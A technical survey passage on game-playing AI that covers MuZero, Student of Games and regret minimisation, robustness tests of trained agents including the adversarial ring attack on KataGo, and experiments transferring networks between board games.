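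Some knowledge of the rules also enters through the format of inputs and moves. The developers knew how draws work in chess, so they gave MuZero's chess version the last 100 board positions, instead of AlphaZero's eight, to let it predict draws correctly. They also designed separate move formats for Go, chess and shogi. For Atari, the input is the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.

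Unlike the Code World Model system, MuZero needs no written rules, but it has to discover them through an enormous amount of play.

### MuZero's results in board games and Atari

With 800 simulations per move for both programs, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go while using a smaller network. In Go, MuZero's search with its learned model also matched AlphaZero's search with the true rules at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches in training. This is impressive because errors in a learned model could easily have accumulated over long lines of play.

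The same method also works on Atari games, which AlphaZero wasn't designed for because they have one player and award points during play. Across 57 games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score. R2D2, the best earlier agent, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the 57 games. The developers kept the core of the algorithm but changed several settings for Atari. For example, they used 50 simulations per move and discounted later rewards.

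The median doesn't show that MuZero scored below the human tester in six games. It scored zero in two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, while the human scored 6,464 in Pitfall. Both games are known for giving rewards so rarely that an agent exploring more or less at random seldom finds any. A method that learns from rewards then has little to learn from, however good its search is. Even where MuZero beat the human baseline, its Atari play, like that of earlier agents, wasn't superhuman in the strict sense that its board game play was.

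MuZero plays both Atari and Go, but search contributed less in Atari. There, more simulations helped only up to about 100 per move, and MuZero played well with just one. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate for Atari.

### Why hidden information defeats ordinary search

Neither AlphaZero nor MuZero can play poker properly. *AlphaZe∗∗*, a paper that adapts AlphaZero's approach to games of hidden information, explains that the basic reason is that AlphaZero's planning assumes a fully visible environment. Having the search guess the opponent's cards isn't enough, because with hidden information the value of a situation depends on more than the situation itself.

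In a game with hidden information, the value of a situation can depend on how often a player would have acted differently. AlphaZero's value function cannot represent this, since its only input is the position. Suppose one player hides a coin with heads or tails facing up, and the other guesses which. A correct guess wins a point from the hider, and a wrong guess loses one. The coin is now lying heads up. If the hider always chooses heads, the guesser will say "heads" every time, and the situation is worth −1 to the hider. If the hider chooses each side half the time, the guesser can do no better than chance, and the same situation is worth 0.

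The best policy here is to choose heads half the time. When both players do as well as possible against each other's policies, so that neither can gain by changing their own, the pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy can't lose on average, apart from any disadvantage built into the player's role, whatever the opponent does. *Exploitability* measures how far two policies are from this ideal:

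exploitability = (the most player 1 could win against policy 2 + the most player 2 could win against policy 1) / 2

If the hider chooses heads 60% of the time, a guesser who always says "heads" wins 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per round. If the guesser's policy is a fair coin toss, the hider can win nothing, so the exploitability of the pair is the average of 0.2 and 0, which is 0.1.

Standard methods can remain highly exploitable even in tiny games. The supplement to *Student of Games* (2021), a preprint by Schmid and colleagues, reports tests in Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck. A version of Monte Carlo tree search that samples possible hidden cards had a best exploitability of 465 thousandths of a chip per hand. DQN, which did well on Atari games, levelled off at about 900. A third method, A2C, reached 78, so methods that learn by reward don't all fail equally badly.

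### Regret and the growing tree

Strong poker programs instead rely on *counterfactual regret minimization*, or CFR. A player's regret for an action is how much better the player would have done by taking it. CFR adds up each action's regret over many rounds and chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals.

In rock, paper, scissors, a player who plays rock against paper gets −1. Paper would have got 0 and scissors +1, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the opponent learns in the same way, both players' choices keep changing, but their averages over many rounds approach the equilibrium of one third for each action.

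CFR keeps separate totals for each decision point in a poker game. It weights them by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices would be to let the player reach that point if the player were trying to. This weighting is the "counterfactual" part, and it lets a player learn about situations that their current policy avoids.

Ordinary CFR repeatedly goes through the whole game or samples from it, while Student of Games (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2023) applies CFR to a small part of the game at a time. Its search starts with a small tree of future situations, then alternates between updating the regrets throughout the tree and expanding it. To expand the tree, the search follows promising lines of play and adds new situations where they leave the tree. It chooses these lines by giving equal weight to an AlphaZero-style formula and the policy that CFR has found so far. In chess and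 Go, the search adds only the most promising new move, since one good move is enough, but in poker it adds them all because a good player has to mix several actions.

A neural network estimates the values at the edge of the tree, as in AlphaZero, but its input and output are different. The input contains everything public, such as the bets and the shared cards, and the probability of each hand that each player might hold. The output gives a value for every possible hand of both players and a policy for every possible hand of the player to move. This solves the problem in the coin game, because the input now includes the probability that the hider chose heads.

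Student of Games has to search again at each decision, and two separate searches might produce policies that don't fit together. For instance, a player could plan to bluff often in one search and assume in the next that they rarely bluff. To prevent this, the system carries over from the previous search the probabilities it assigned to its own possible hands and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. These constrain the new search so that the opponent can't gain from the change of policy. The network learns from self-play, using both the results of games and new searches of situations that came up in earlier searches.

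### The guarantee and its conditions

Schmid and colleagues prove an upper limit on how exploitable this procedure can be:

exploitability ≤ (5D + 2) × (Fε + NU√(A/T))

D is the number of times the system searches again during a game, and T is the number of rounds of updating in each search. ε is the value network's error. F measures the size of the tree's edge, and N measures the size of its interior. A is the largest number of actions at any decision, and U is the largest possible difference in value between two strategies.

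Quadrupling the number of search rounds halves the second term in the bracket. The first term doesn't shrink with more rounds, so no amount of search can guarantee good play if the network is inaccurate. The whole limit also grows with the number of searches. With ten searches after the first, the multiplier is 52.

This result is valuable because neither AlphaZero's search nor sampling of hidden cards has such a limit in games like poker. But the theorem takes ε as given, and the system can reduce ε for each game only by training on that game. Schmid and colleagues also argue that training would eventually reach the right values, but only with unlimited search and an exponential amount of memory. The theorem covers games between two players with opposed interests. With more players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player in the same way.

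In Leduc poker and on a small map of the board game Scotland Yard, the researchers could calculate exploitability exactly. It fell with more training and with more search, as the theory suggests. They couldn't calculate it in full-sized poker, so the evidence there comes from matches.

### What Student of Games gains and loses

Student of Games plays four quite different games. In Scotland Yard, a team of detectives pursues a player whose location is usually secret, so both sides must plan many moves ahead under uncertainty. The table uses Elo ratings for chess and Go, in which a 400-point difference means the stronger player should score about 91%.

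| Game | Student of Games | Specialized programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, above a fast Stockfish | +420 | AlphaZero +592; Stockfish with 16 threads and 4 seconds +530 |
| Go, above the program GnuGo | +1,970 | AlphaZero +3,139; Pachi +869 |
| Two-player no-limit poker, thousandths of a big blind won per hand against the program Slumbot | +7 | Modicum +11; ReBeL +45; Supremus +176 |
| Scotland Yard, against the program PimBot | Won 55% | PimBot was the strongest known program |

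Student of Games gives up some playing strength for its generality, and how much varies a lot by game. In chess, it trails AlphaZero by 172 Elo points, so AlphaZero should score about 73% against it. In Go, it trails by 1,169 points and won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, even though it ran twice as many simulations. Schmid and colleagues suspect that ordinary tree search is more efficient than CFR when nothing is hidden from the players.

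By the strict standard, the evidence that Student of Games is superhuman is much weaker than the evidence for AlphaZero. The researchers place it at about the level of a top amateur in Go, possibly a professional. Its chess is probably superhuman, since it was stronger than Stockfish with four threads and one second per move, although the paper claims only the level of human experts or professionals. In poker it narrowly beat the best openly available program and heavily beat a second program designed to find weaknesses, but neither result shows how it would do against top professionals. Its opponent in Scotland Yard was PimBot, which had previously won 34 of 50 games against the computer player in a Nintendo version of the game. That record is little evidence of how PimBot compares with the best humans.

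Researchers also adapted Student of Games to each game more than the phrase "unified algorithm" suggests. The chess and Go versions use AlphaZero's network design, while the poker and Scotland Yard versions use a simpler one without convolution. Poker allows up to 20,000 different actions, but *Student of Games*, in its preprint version, reports that the program could only fold, call, or raise by a single amount, chosen at random for each hand between half the pot and the whole pot. The search also updated its regrets 100 times for every expansion of the tree in poker, but only once for every ten expansions in the Go matches.

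The method is also limited within games of hidden information, because the network needs a probability for every hidden arrangement that fits the public information. This is practical in Texas hold'em, which has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, but in Stratego players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, so the number of arrangements is enormous. In *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) say that established learning and search methods fail when so much is hidden. They introduce Ataraxos, a new system for Stratego that they also built from general techniques.

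### What the first game saves on the second

We can now compare what each system kept and what it had to learn again.

| System | Fixed across games | Supplied by people for each game | Relearned for each game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Search, loss, main network design, nearly all settings | Complete rules, input and move formats, noise level, maximum length | All weights, and so the whole policy and value function |
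| MuZero | Search and the three-function design, with some different settings for Atari | An environment to practise in, legal moves in the actual position, input and move formats | All weights, including the model of how the game works |
| Student of Games | Growing-tree search, regret updates, training by self-play | Rules, what each player can see, network type, search settings, reduced betting in poker | All weights, including the values of hidden hands |

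If playing one game taught a system something useful for another, the second game should need less practice. We can express the saving as

saving = 1 − (cost of the second game after the first) / (cost of the second game alone)

A saving of 0.3 would mean 30% less practice, and a negative saving would mean that learning the first game increased the practice needed for the second. AlphaZero used the following amounts of self-play.

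| Game | Chips × hours | Chip-hours | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 5,000 × 9 | 45,000 | Random |
| Shogi | 5,000 × 12 | 60,000 | Random |
| Go | 5,000 × 312 | 1,560,000 | Random |

The total is about 1.67 million chip-hours, whichever game we count first. Every run began with random weights, so learning chess first saved no training on shogi. AlphaZero overtook the reference program after four hours in chess and two hours in shogi. That difference reflects the games and the strength of the two reference programs, not anything carried over from chess.

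MuZero also learned each game from scratch, across many more games. Training on each Atari game took 12 hours on 40 chips, or 480 chip-hours. The main version used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. The 57th game took as much training as the first, and all 57 together took about 600 years of play. A version that needed less play reached a median score of 731% with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days. It did so by reusing its earlier experience of the same game, so it also carried nothing over from one game to the next.

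Student of Games had a separate, full training run for each game: 3 million steps in chess, 1 million in Go, 1.1 million in poker and 17 million in Scotland Yard. These steps aren't comparable between games.

AlphaZero probably saved a lot of human work, although nobody measured how much. For chess and shogi, it reused settings that DeepMind had found for AlphaGo Zero with an automatic search. Its developers needed the rules and a suitable format for each game, and within hours of training it beat the engines that people had adapted to chess and shogi by hand.

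These results are strong evidence that the method works across a wide class of games. The evidence is more convincing because the developers reused settings from Go for games that suit the network less well, and repeated training runs reached similar strength. However, unlike entrants in the general game playing competitions, the developers chose the games themselves, and all the games had clear outcomes and fast simulators.

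The same results are no evidence for or against the idea that a strategy learned in one game helps in another, because the researchers didn't test it. The chess player may have learned something about attacking kings that would have shortened its training in shogi. To find out, DeepMind could have trained one shogi player from the chess weights, with new input and output layers, and another from random weights, then compared their strength after the same amount of training.

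## Whether superhuman skill survives changes to the same game

AlphaZero learned chess by playing copies of itself from one starting position under one set of rules. Changing the opponent, the starting position or the rules without retraining the network shows how much of its skill depended on that one. This is easier than testing a network on another game, because the inputs and controls can usually stay the same.

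### How to run the check

Researchers train a system on one version of a game, freeze its weights, and test it on copies that each differ in one way. They may change the appearance (new colours), the layout (an added wall), the rules (a different way to win), the software version (an update that alters some characters' abilities) or the opponent (a player who looks for weaknesses).

A lower score on the changed version isn't enough to show that skill was lost, because the change may have made the game harder for everyone. A fairer measure uses a reference system that trained on the changed version from the start, with all scores taken on that version:

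share of skill kept = (old system's score − random score) / (reference system's score − random score)

Suppose the old system scores 400 on the original game and 150 on the changed one, where random play scores 10 and the reference system scores 290. Its score has fallen by more than 60%, but it has kept half its skill, because it beats random play by 140 points and the reference system beats it by 280. If a reference system is too expensive, testers can instead choose changes that make the game easier. People should do at least as well on the easier game, so a large fall in the system's score counts against it.

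Experiments rarely meet all of these conditions. The most common problem is that the system wasn't superhuman before the change, so the experiment shows how a learning method behaves but not whether superhuman skill survives.

### Breakout with the paddle moved

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the ordinary game and tested it on four variations without further training. They compared it with their own system, the Schema Network.

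| Variation | A3C, screen image only | A3C, with added object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to keep in the air, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on ordinary Breakout, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. It learns small rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens to the ball when it meets the paddle, and then works backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. A rule about the ball and the paddle still holds when the paddle is higher up. A3C instead learns a policy, which is a mapping from each kind of screen to an action, and after the change the screens no longer match the ones it learned from.

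This experiment doesn't prove that game-playing networks fail when a few pixels move, though people often cite it as proof. Kansky and colleagues report no A3C score for ordinary Breakout, so readers can't calculate how much its score fell when the game changed. A3C may have been a weak player even before the change, because it was trained on 200,000 frames, while MuZero's main version used 20 billion per Atari game. The Schema Network also had help, since it received a ready-made list of objects instead of an image.

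*HackAtari* (2024) broadened the check by introducing 50 variations on 16 Atari games, and reports that deep reinforcement learning agents struggle when the goal changes slightly. The collection had grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games by the time of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). Most of the variations simplify the game, so they are a good test for shortcuts, which are habits that earned points in the original game for reasons unrelated to its real goal.

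### How many levels a network needs to see

A network trained on a video game may learn the particular levels it trained on instead of how to play the game. To measure this, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built 16 simple games, together called Procgen. A program randomly generates each game's levels, varying the layout, the artwork and where enemies appear, so there are always new levels for testing.

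The researchers trained networks on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, then tested them on new levels. In almost every game, networks trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding more levels eventually raised scores even on the training levels, probably because the easier levels prepared the network for the harder ones. When trained on the same 500 levels, larger networks also did better on new levels than smaller ones.

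In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained networks on levels that always came in the same order, much as they do in Atari games. The networks became competent at the first several levels in most of the games. When the order was shuffled, scores fell so far that the researchers concluded the networks had learned almost nothing about the levels in general, a problem that the training scores alone would not have shown.

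Networks trained on Procgen weren't compared with expert humans, so the results are about learning in general, not superhuman skill. Luo and colleagues add that a policy's success on levels held out of training doesn't show that it would transfer to a different game.

### OpenAI Five and the updates to Dota 2

Dota 2 is a commercial game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities. Its publisher, Valve, regularly changes the heroes, items and map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI kept training its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, through ten months of these updates and of changes to OpenAI's own software. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

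OpenAI called its method *surgery*. After each change, engineers converted the old network into one that fitted the new version, aiming for

π_new(o) = π_old(o) for every observation o

The new network should initially choose actions with the same probabilities as the old one. If an update adds a new kind of input, for example, the weights connecting it to the rest of the network can start at zero, so that it has no effect until training changes them. For some changes, the new network could match the old one only approximately. OpenAI performed more than twenty of these surgeries, and it moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG.

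OpenAI Five adapted to game updates through fine-tuning, because training continued after every surgery. The old skill was clearly a useful starting point, but we can't infer from this success how well a frozen network would have played after an update.

To find out what surgery had saved, OpenAI trained a second player, Rerun, from scratch on the final version.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
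| Starting point | Random weights, then over twenty surgeries | Random weights |
| Computing, in petaflop/s-days | 770 | 150 |
| Duration | Ten months | Two months, by the paper's account |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Twenty restarts, each using as much computation as Rerun, would have taken about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly four times what OpenAI Five used. A petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10^15 calculations per second. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting every time would have stretched the project from ten months to 40. That estimate assumes Rerun took two months, but the dates they give for it, 18 May to 12 June, span less than four weeks.

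Rerun also ended up much stronger than OpenAI Five. This may be partly because it had the final settings from the start, which OpenAI had found only by working on OpenAI Five. But OpenAI Five's skill had levelled off below Rerun's, so carrying old weights through many changes may have done lasting harm to its play.

OpenAI also tested OpenAI Five against a wide range of opponents by letting the public play it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Humans abandoned 3,140 of those games, some before play had really begun, but it still won 99.0% of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. These results are good evidence that its skill didn't depend on one style of opponent, though only under the restricted rules it had trained on, which allowed 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out several items.

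### The attack on KataGo

Four days of public play is a fairly limited search for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched much harder by training a neural network solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does.

The attacker started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's would have produced another ordinary Go player. Unlike AlphaZero's tree search, the attacker's search used KataGo's network to choose the moves on KataGo's turns, so the attacker planned against the way KataGo actually plays instead of against a perfect opponent. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, so the researchers began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to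 stronger versions and deeper search as the attacker improved.

The first attacker used 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Because these wins depended heavily on a technicality, the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all of its next 1,000 games.

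A second attacker, trained against this repaired version with 14% as much computing as KataGo's training took, found a real weakness in how KataGo plays Go. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker sets up a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

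| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None (network only), repaired version | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096, repaired version | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 4,096, original version | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million, original version | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million, original version | 72% of 50 games |

According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 simulations per move. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

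The attacker loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to make rings himself without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

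KataGo is stronger than the best humans when they play normal Go, but not reliably stronger than an expert who knows about rings. Anyone who calls a program superhuman should therefore specify whether its opponents had a chance to study it.

### Why high average strength leaves gaps

A win rate is an average over the positions that come up in play. Suppose a program wins a share w of games in which a certain kind of position never arises, and a share u of those in which it does. If the position arises in a share q of games, then

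overall win rate = (1 − q)w + qu

Suppose a program wins only 5% of games that reach a particular position, which normally arises in one game in 10,000, and 99% of all other games. Its overall win rate is 98.99%. The weakness lowers that rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice in an ordinary match. But an opponent who knows about the position can aim for it. If they reach it in 95% of games, the program's win rate falls to about 10%, although the program hasn't changed.

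In self-play, each copy gains by exploiting the other's mistakes, and an idealized form of this process leads to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. In practice, both copies have the same weaknesses. If neither can attack a ring effectively, rings survive in their games, and the value function is trained to rate them as safe. Search doesn't easily correct this because it relies on the same value function to evaluate the positions where it stops looking ahead.

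An attacker's win rate is therefore a lower limit on a program's *exploitability*, as defined earlier for poker. A program may still be exploitable after an attack fails, because the attacker may have given up too soon.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against the new network, which used 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much compute as its original training, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

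In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. The first defence had an attacker and KataGo take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution might lead the network to judge a group's safety from local patterns, which would fail for large rings.

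| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo-style simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 81% | 512 |
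| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The nine-round program beat all eight earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games against it when the program ran 4,096 simulations per move. But the program still had to learn each variety of ring separately, although to a person they look much alike and are about equally easy to handle. The gift attack, which didn't use a ring, led KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing.

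The vision transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they can't show how well today's KataGo would resist attacks. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitability among the flaws of programs trained this way, but it cites the earlier attacks and doesn't report a new one. It also mentions that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn.

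### Chess from unusual positions

Chess960 is a milder change of layout. It shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces and keeps the other rules of chess nearly the same. Memorized openings become useless, but general skill should still apply.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a small chess network without search had a rating of 2,054 in ordinary fast chess on the website Lichess, but only 1,539 in Chess960 against other bots. Within one rating pool, the weaker of two players that far apart should score about 5%. These ratings come from different pools, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much skill the network lost.

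Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár ran a more thorough test in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). They trained a larger network to copy Stockfish's choices in about 525 million positions. They excluded from training every position that can arise only after a pawn's promotion, such as one with three white queens, and later tested the network on such positions. The network chose its moves without search or a list of legal moves.

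| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had evidently learned how the pieces move, not just which moves are common in familiar positions, but its choice of moves suffered more. Whole games are better evidence of the loss than agreement with Stockfish, which exaggerates it at the start of a game, when several moves may be equally good. In a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished 115 rating points above Stockfish's level 2 in ordinary chess and 124 below it in Chess960, a drop of about 240 points.

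On Lichess, however, the same network was rated 1,550 in ordinary chess and 1,571 in Chess960, so it appeared to lose no skill there. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorized openings and get worse in Chess960, while Stockfish calculates as usual. If so, a loss of skill can go unnoticed when the opponents get worse too, which is a good reason to test against an opponent that the change doesn't affect.

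The network, which had learned from games in which the aim was checkmate, also played Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. It still made legal moves 96% of the time, but it came last in its tournament and was rated above only 8% of players on Lichess.

Chess results from language models show why testers should change one thing at a time. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares ordinary positions with ones made by placing pieces at random. The models made many more illegal moves in the random positions, but the player to move was in check in 54% of those positions, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. Even GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 22% of the random positions with check. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in random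 positions occurred when the player was in check. Much of the apparent difficulty with unfamiliar boards was therefore difficulty with check, although error rates rose somewhat even without it.

None of these chess players is superhuman. The 2025 network plays at about the level of an average Lichess player, and the evidence that strong skill can fail in unusual positions still comes mainly from Go. A useful next test would repeat the Chess960 experiment with a network of AlphaZero's strength, with and without search, to measure how much of any drop in skill search can recover.

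### What more varied training can repair

Training on a wider range of situations mostly fixes this problem when developers can foresee the changes and generate many examples of them. Ten thousand Procgen training levels were enough to close the gap between performance on those levels and on new ones. OpenAI Five practised with randomly chosen heroes and items, and it performed well against thousands of human teams. KataGo's developer made it nearly immune to the original attacker by devoting a tiny fraction of its training games to the problem.

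Varied training helps much less when the relevant feature never varies. *HackAtari* cites CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, where agents learned the wrong goal despite randomly generated levels and artwork. If the coin is always at the end of a level, "reach the end" and "get the coin" earn the same reward, and training on more levels won't separate the two goals unless developers think to move the coin.

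An opponent who adapts is even harder to defend against, because they will look for weaknesses the training didn't cover. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues ran out of attacks to train on while the program still had weaknesses. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, and Wang and colleagues also think it plausible that much more training of this kind would make KataGo impractical to exploit. They may be right, since each repair did make the next attack harder, but nobody had demonstrated it by the time of the 2024 tests.

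The attackers had the important advantage of unlimited practice against a frozen copy of KataGo. The ring attacker did much worse against two programs it had never faced in practice, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could also defend itself by continuing to learn while opponents search for its weaknesses, but they didn't test this.

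## Moving a trained network from one game to another

AlphaZero's developers did not test whether a network trained on chess needs less training to learn shogi. Other researchers have run such experiments on smaller board games, video games and word games for language models, usually comparing the transferred network with one trained only on the second game. The effects of training on the first game range from large gains to much worse play in the second.

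### Measuring what the first game was worth

McEwan and Thielscher, in *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, list the usual measures. Three of them compare the transferred network with a fresh one on the second game:

- jumpstart = transferred network's score before any training on the second game − fresh network's score before training
- time saved = fresh network's training time to a set level − transferred network's training time to that level
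- final gain = transferred network's final score − fresh network's final score

If any of these three measures is below zero, transfer is negative on that measure. Transfer can be positive on one measure and negative on another, since a network may start well and still end up weaker than one trained from scratch.

All three leave out the cost of the first game. To include it, we can calculate

total saving = fresh network's time − (time spent on the first game + transferred network's time)

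The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a network has trained for 60 hours on one game before it moves to another.

| | Fresh network | Transferred network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before training on the second game | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Hours on the second game to reach 1,500 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Rating after 100 hours on the second game | 1,700 | 1,700 | 0 |
| Hours to reach 1,500, including the first game | 40 | 85 | −45 |

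The transferred network reaches 1,500 on the second game in 37.5% less time, but training on both games takes more than twice as long as training on the second alone. If the same weights gave a similar head start in other games, training on n new games would take 60 + 25n hours with transfer and 40n hours without, so transfer would break even at four games and save time from the fifth.

Whether to count the original network's training depends on the question. If a developer already has a trained chess network, only the training time on the new game matters. The same is true in general game playing competitions, where players can train for as long as they like beforehand but typically get ten minutes with the new rules. McEwan and Thielscher report that Generalised AlphaZero, the version of AlphaZero for games written in GDL, needed between one and seven hours of training to beat generic tree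 search in the games where it succeeded. Even in the quickest of those games, transfer would have to cut the training time by more than 80% to fit within ten minutes.

### Fitting one network to two games

Most networks can't simply switch games, because the board, the pieces and the moves all differ. A typical game network ends in a *fully connected* layer, which has a separate weight for each pair of input and output. Connecting every point on a 9×9 board to every point on the same board takes 6,561 weights. Doing the same on a 19×19 board takes 130,321, and there is no obvious way to convert one set into the other.

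Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, avoided this by using convolution throughout, so that a larger board only requires applying the same small detectors in more places. The policy output is also a map of the board, with a number at each point for each kind of move. For the value output, the network condenses its whole map into a fixed amount of information, a step called *global pooling*. Their network for Gomoku (five in a row) has 180,472 weights on both a 9×9 and a 19×19 board. The design didn't seem to weaken play, since networks of this type were among the best in most of the games the researchers tried.

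The pieces are harder to match. The layers of input data, called *channels*, record different things in different games. Soemers and colleagues used Ludii, the general game system mentioned earlier, because it describes every game in a consistent format. They matched channels by a few general rules:

1. Channels with the same job in both games, such as the one that shows whose turn it is, match directly.
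2. If each player has only one type of piece, the first player's pieces match the first player's pieces, and likewise for the second player.
3. If there are several types, pieces with the same name match.
4. Otherwise, a piece matches whichever piece in the first game has the most similar rules, judged by how many edits would turn one description into the other.

The program then copies the weights for each matched channel. Unmatched channels get random weights, or zeros if the network will play without further training.

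Moves also need a shared encoding. In games like Go, where players only place pieces, one channel covers all placements. Games like chess, where pieces move, use 49 channels, one for each combination of seven horizontal and seven vertical distance categories. The outermost categories cover distances of three or more squares in either direction, so some different moves share a channel and get the same probability, and the search has to distinguish them. Transferring a network from a placement game to a movement game copies its one placement channel into all 49. Transferring in the other direction keeps almost nothing the network learned about choosing moves.

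These rules apply to any pair of games in Ludii, so nobody has to design a mapping for each pair. But they compare only what each channel records, not what it means for winning, so a stone in Go counts as the same thing as a stone in Gomoku. *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2023) is the peer-reviewed successor to the 2021 preprint. It argues that researchers have neglected changes in the available moves because popular tests such as Atari and Procgen hardly vary them.

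### Which board games helped each other

In the 2021 experiments, each network trained for 20 hours on eight graphics processors. The researchers then moved it to a second game and played it against a network that had trained for 20 hours on that game. Next, they trained the transferred network on the second game for 20 hours and repeated the match. A win rate of 50% in the later match means transfer made no difference.

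The transferred network also often differed in size from its opponent, because its size depends on the number of channels in the first game. So the researchers ran the fine-tuning again with networks of equal size.

| First game → second game | Win rate with no further training | After 20 more hours | After 20 more hours, equal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku → Connect6 | 37% | 95% | 93% |
| Squava → Connect6 | 16% | 94% | 41% |
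| Minishogi → shogi | 97% | 87% | 65% |
| Hasami Shogi → shogi | 53% | 89% | 67% |
| Connect6 → Dai Hasami Shogi | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Pentalath → Squava | 2% | 47% | 47% |
| Kyoto Shogi → Minishogi | 3% | 36% | 34% |
| Diagonal Hex → Hex, both 13×13 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The most consistent gains came from games in which players try to make a line of pieces. In Connect6, players place two stones per turn on a 19×19 board and try to get six in a row, and networks trained on Gomoku transferred to it very well. With networks of equal size, the win rate after fine-tuning was above 60% in nine of the 30 pairs of line games and below 45% in only one.

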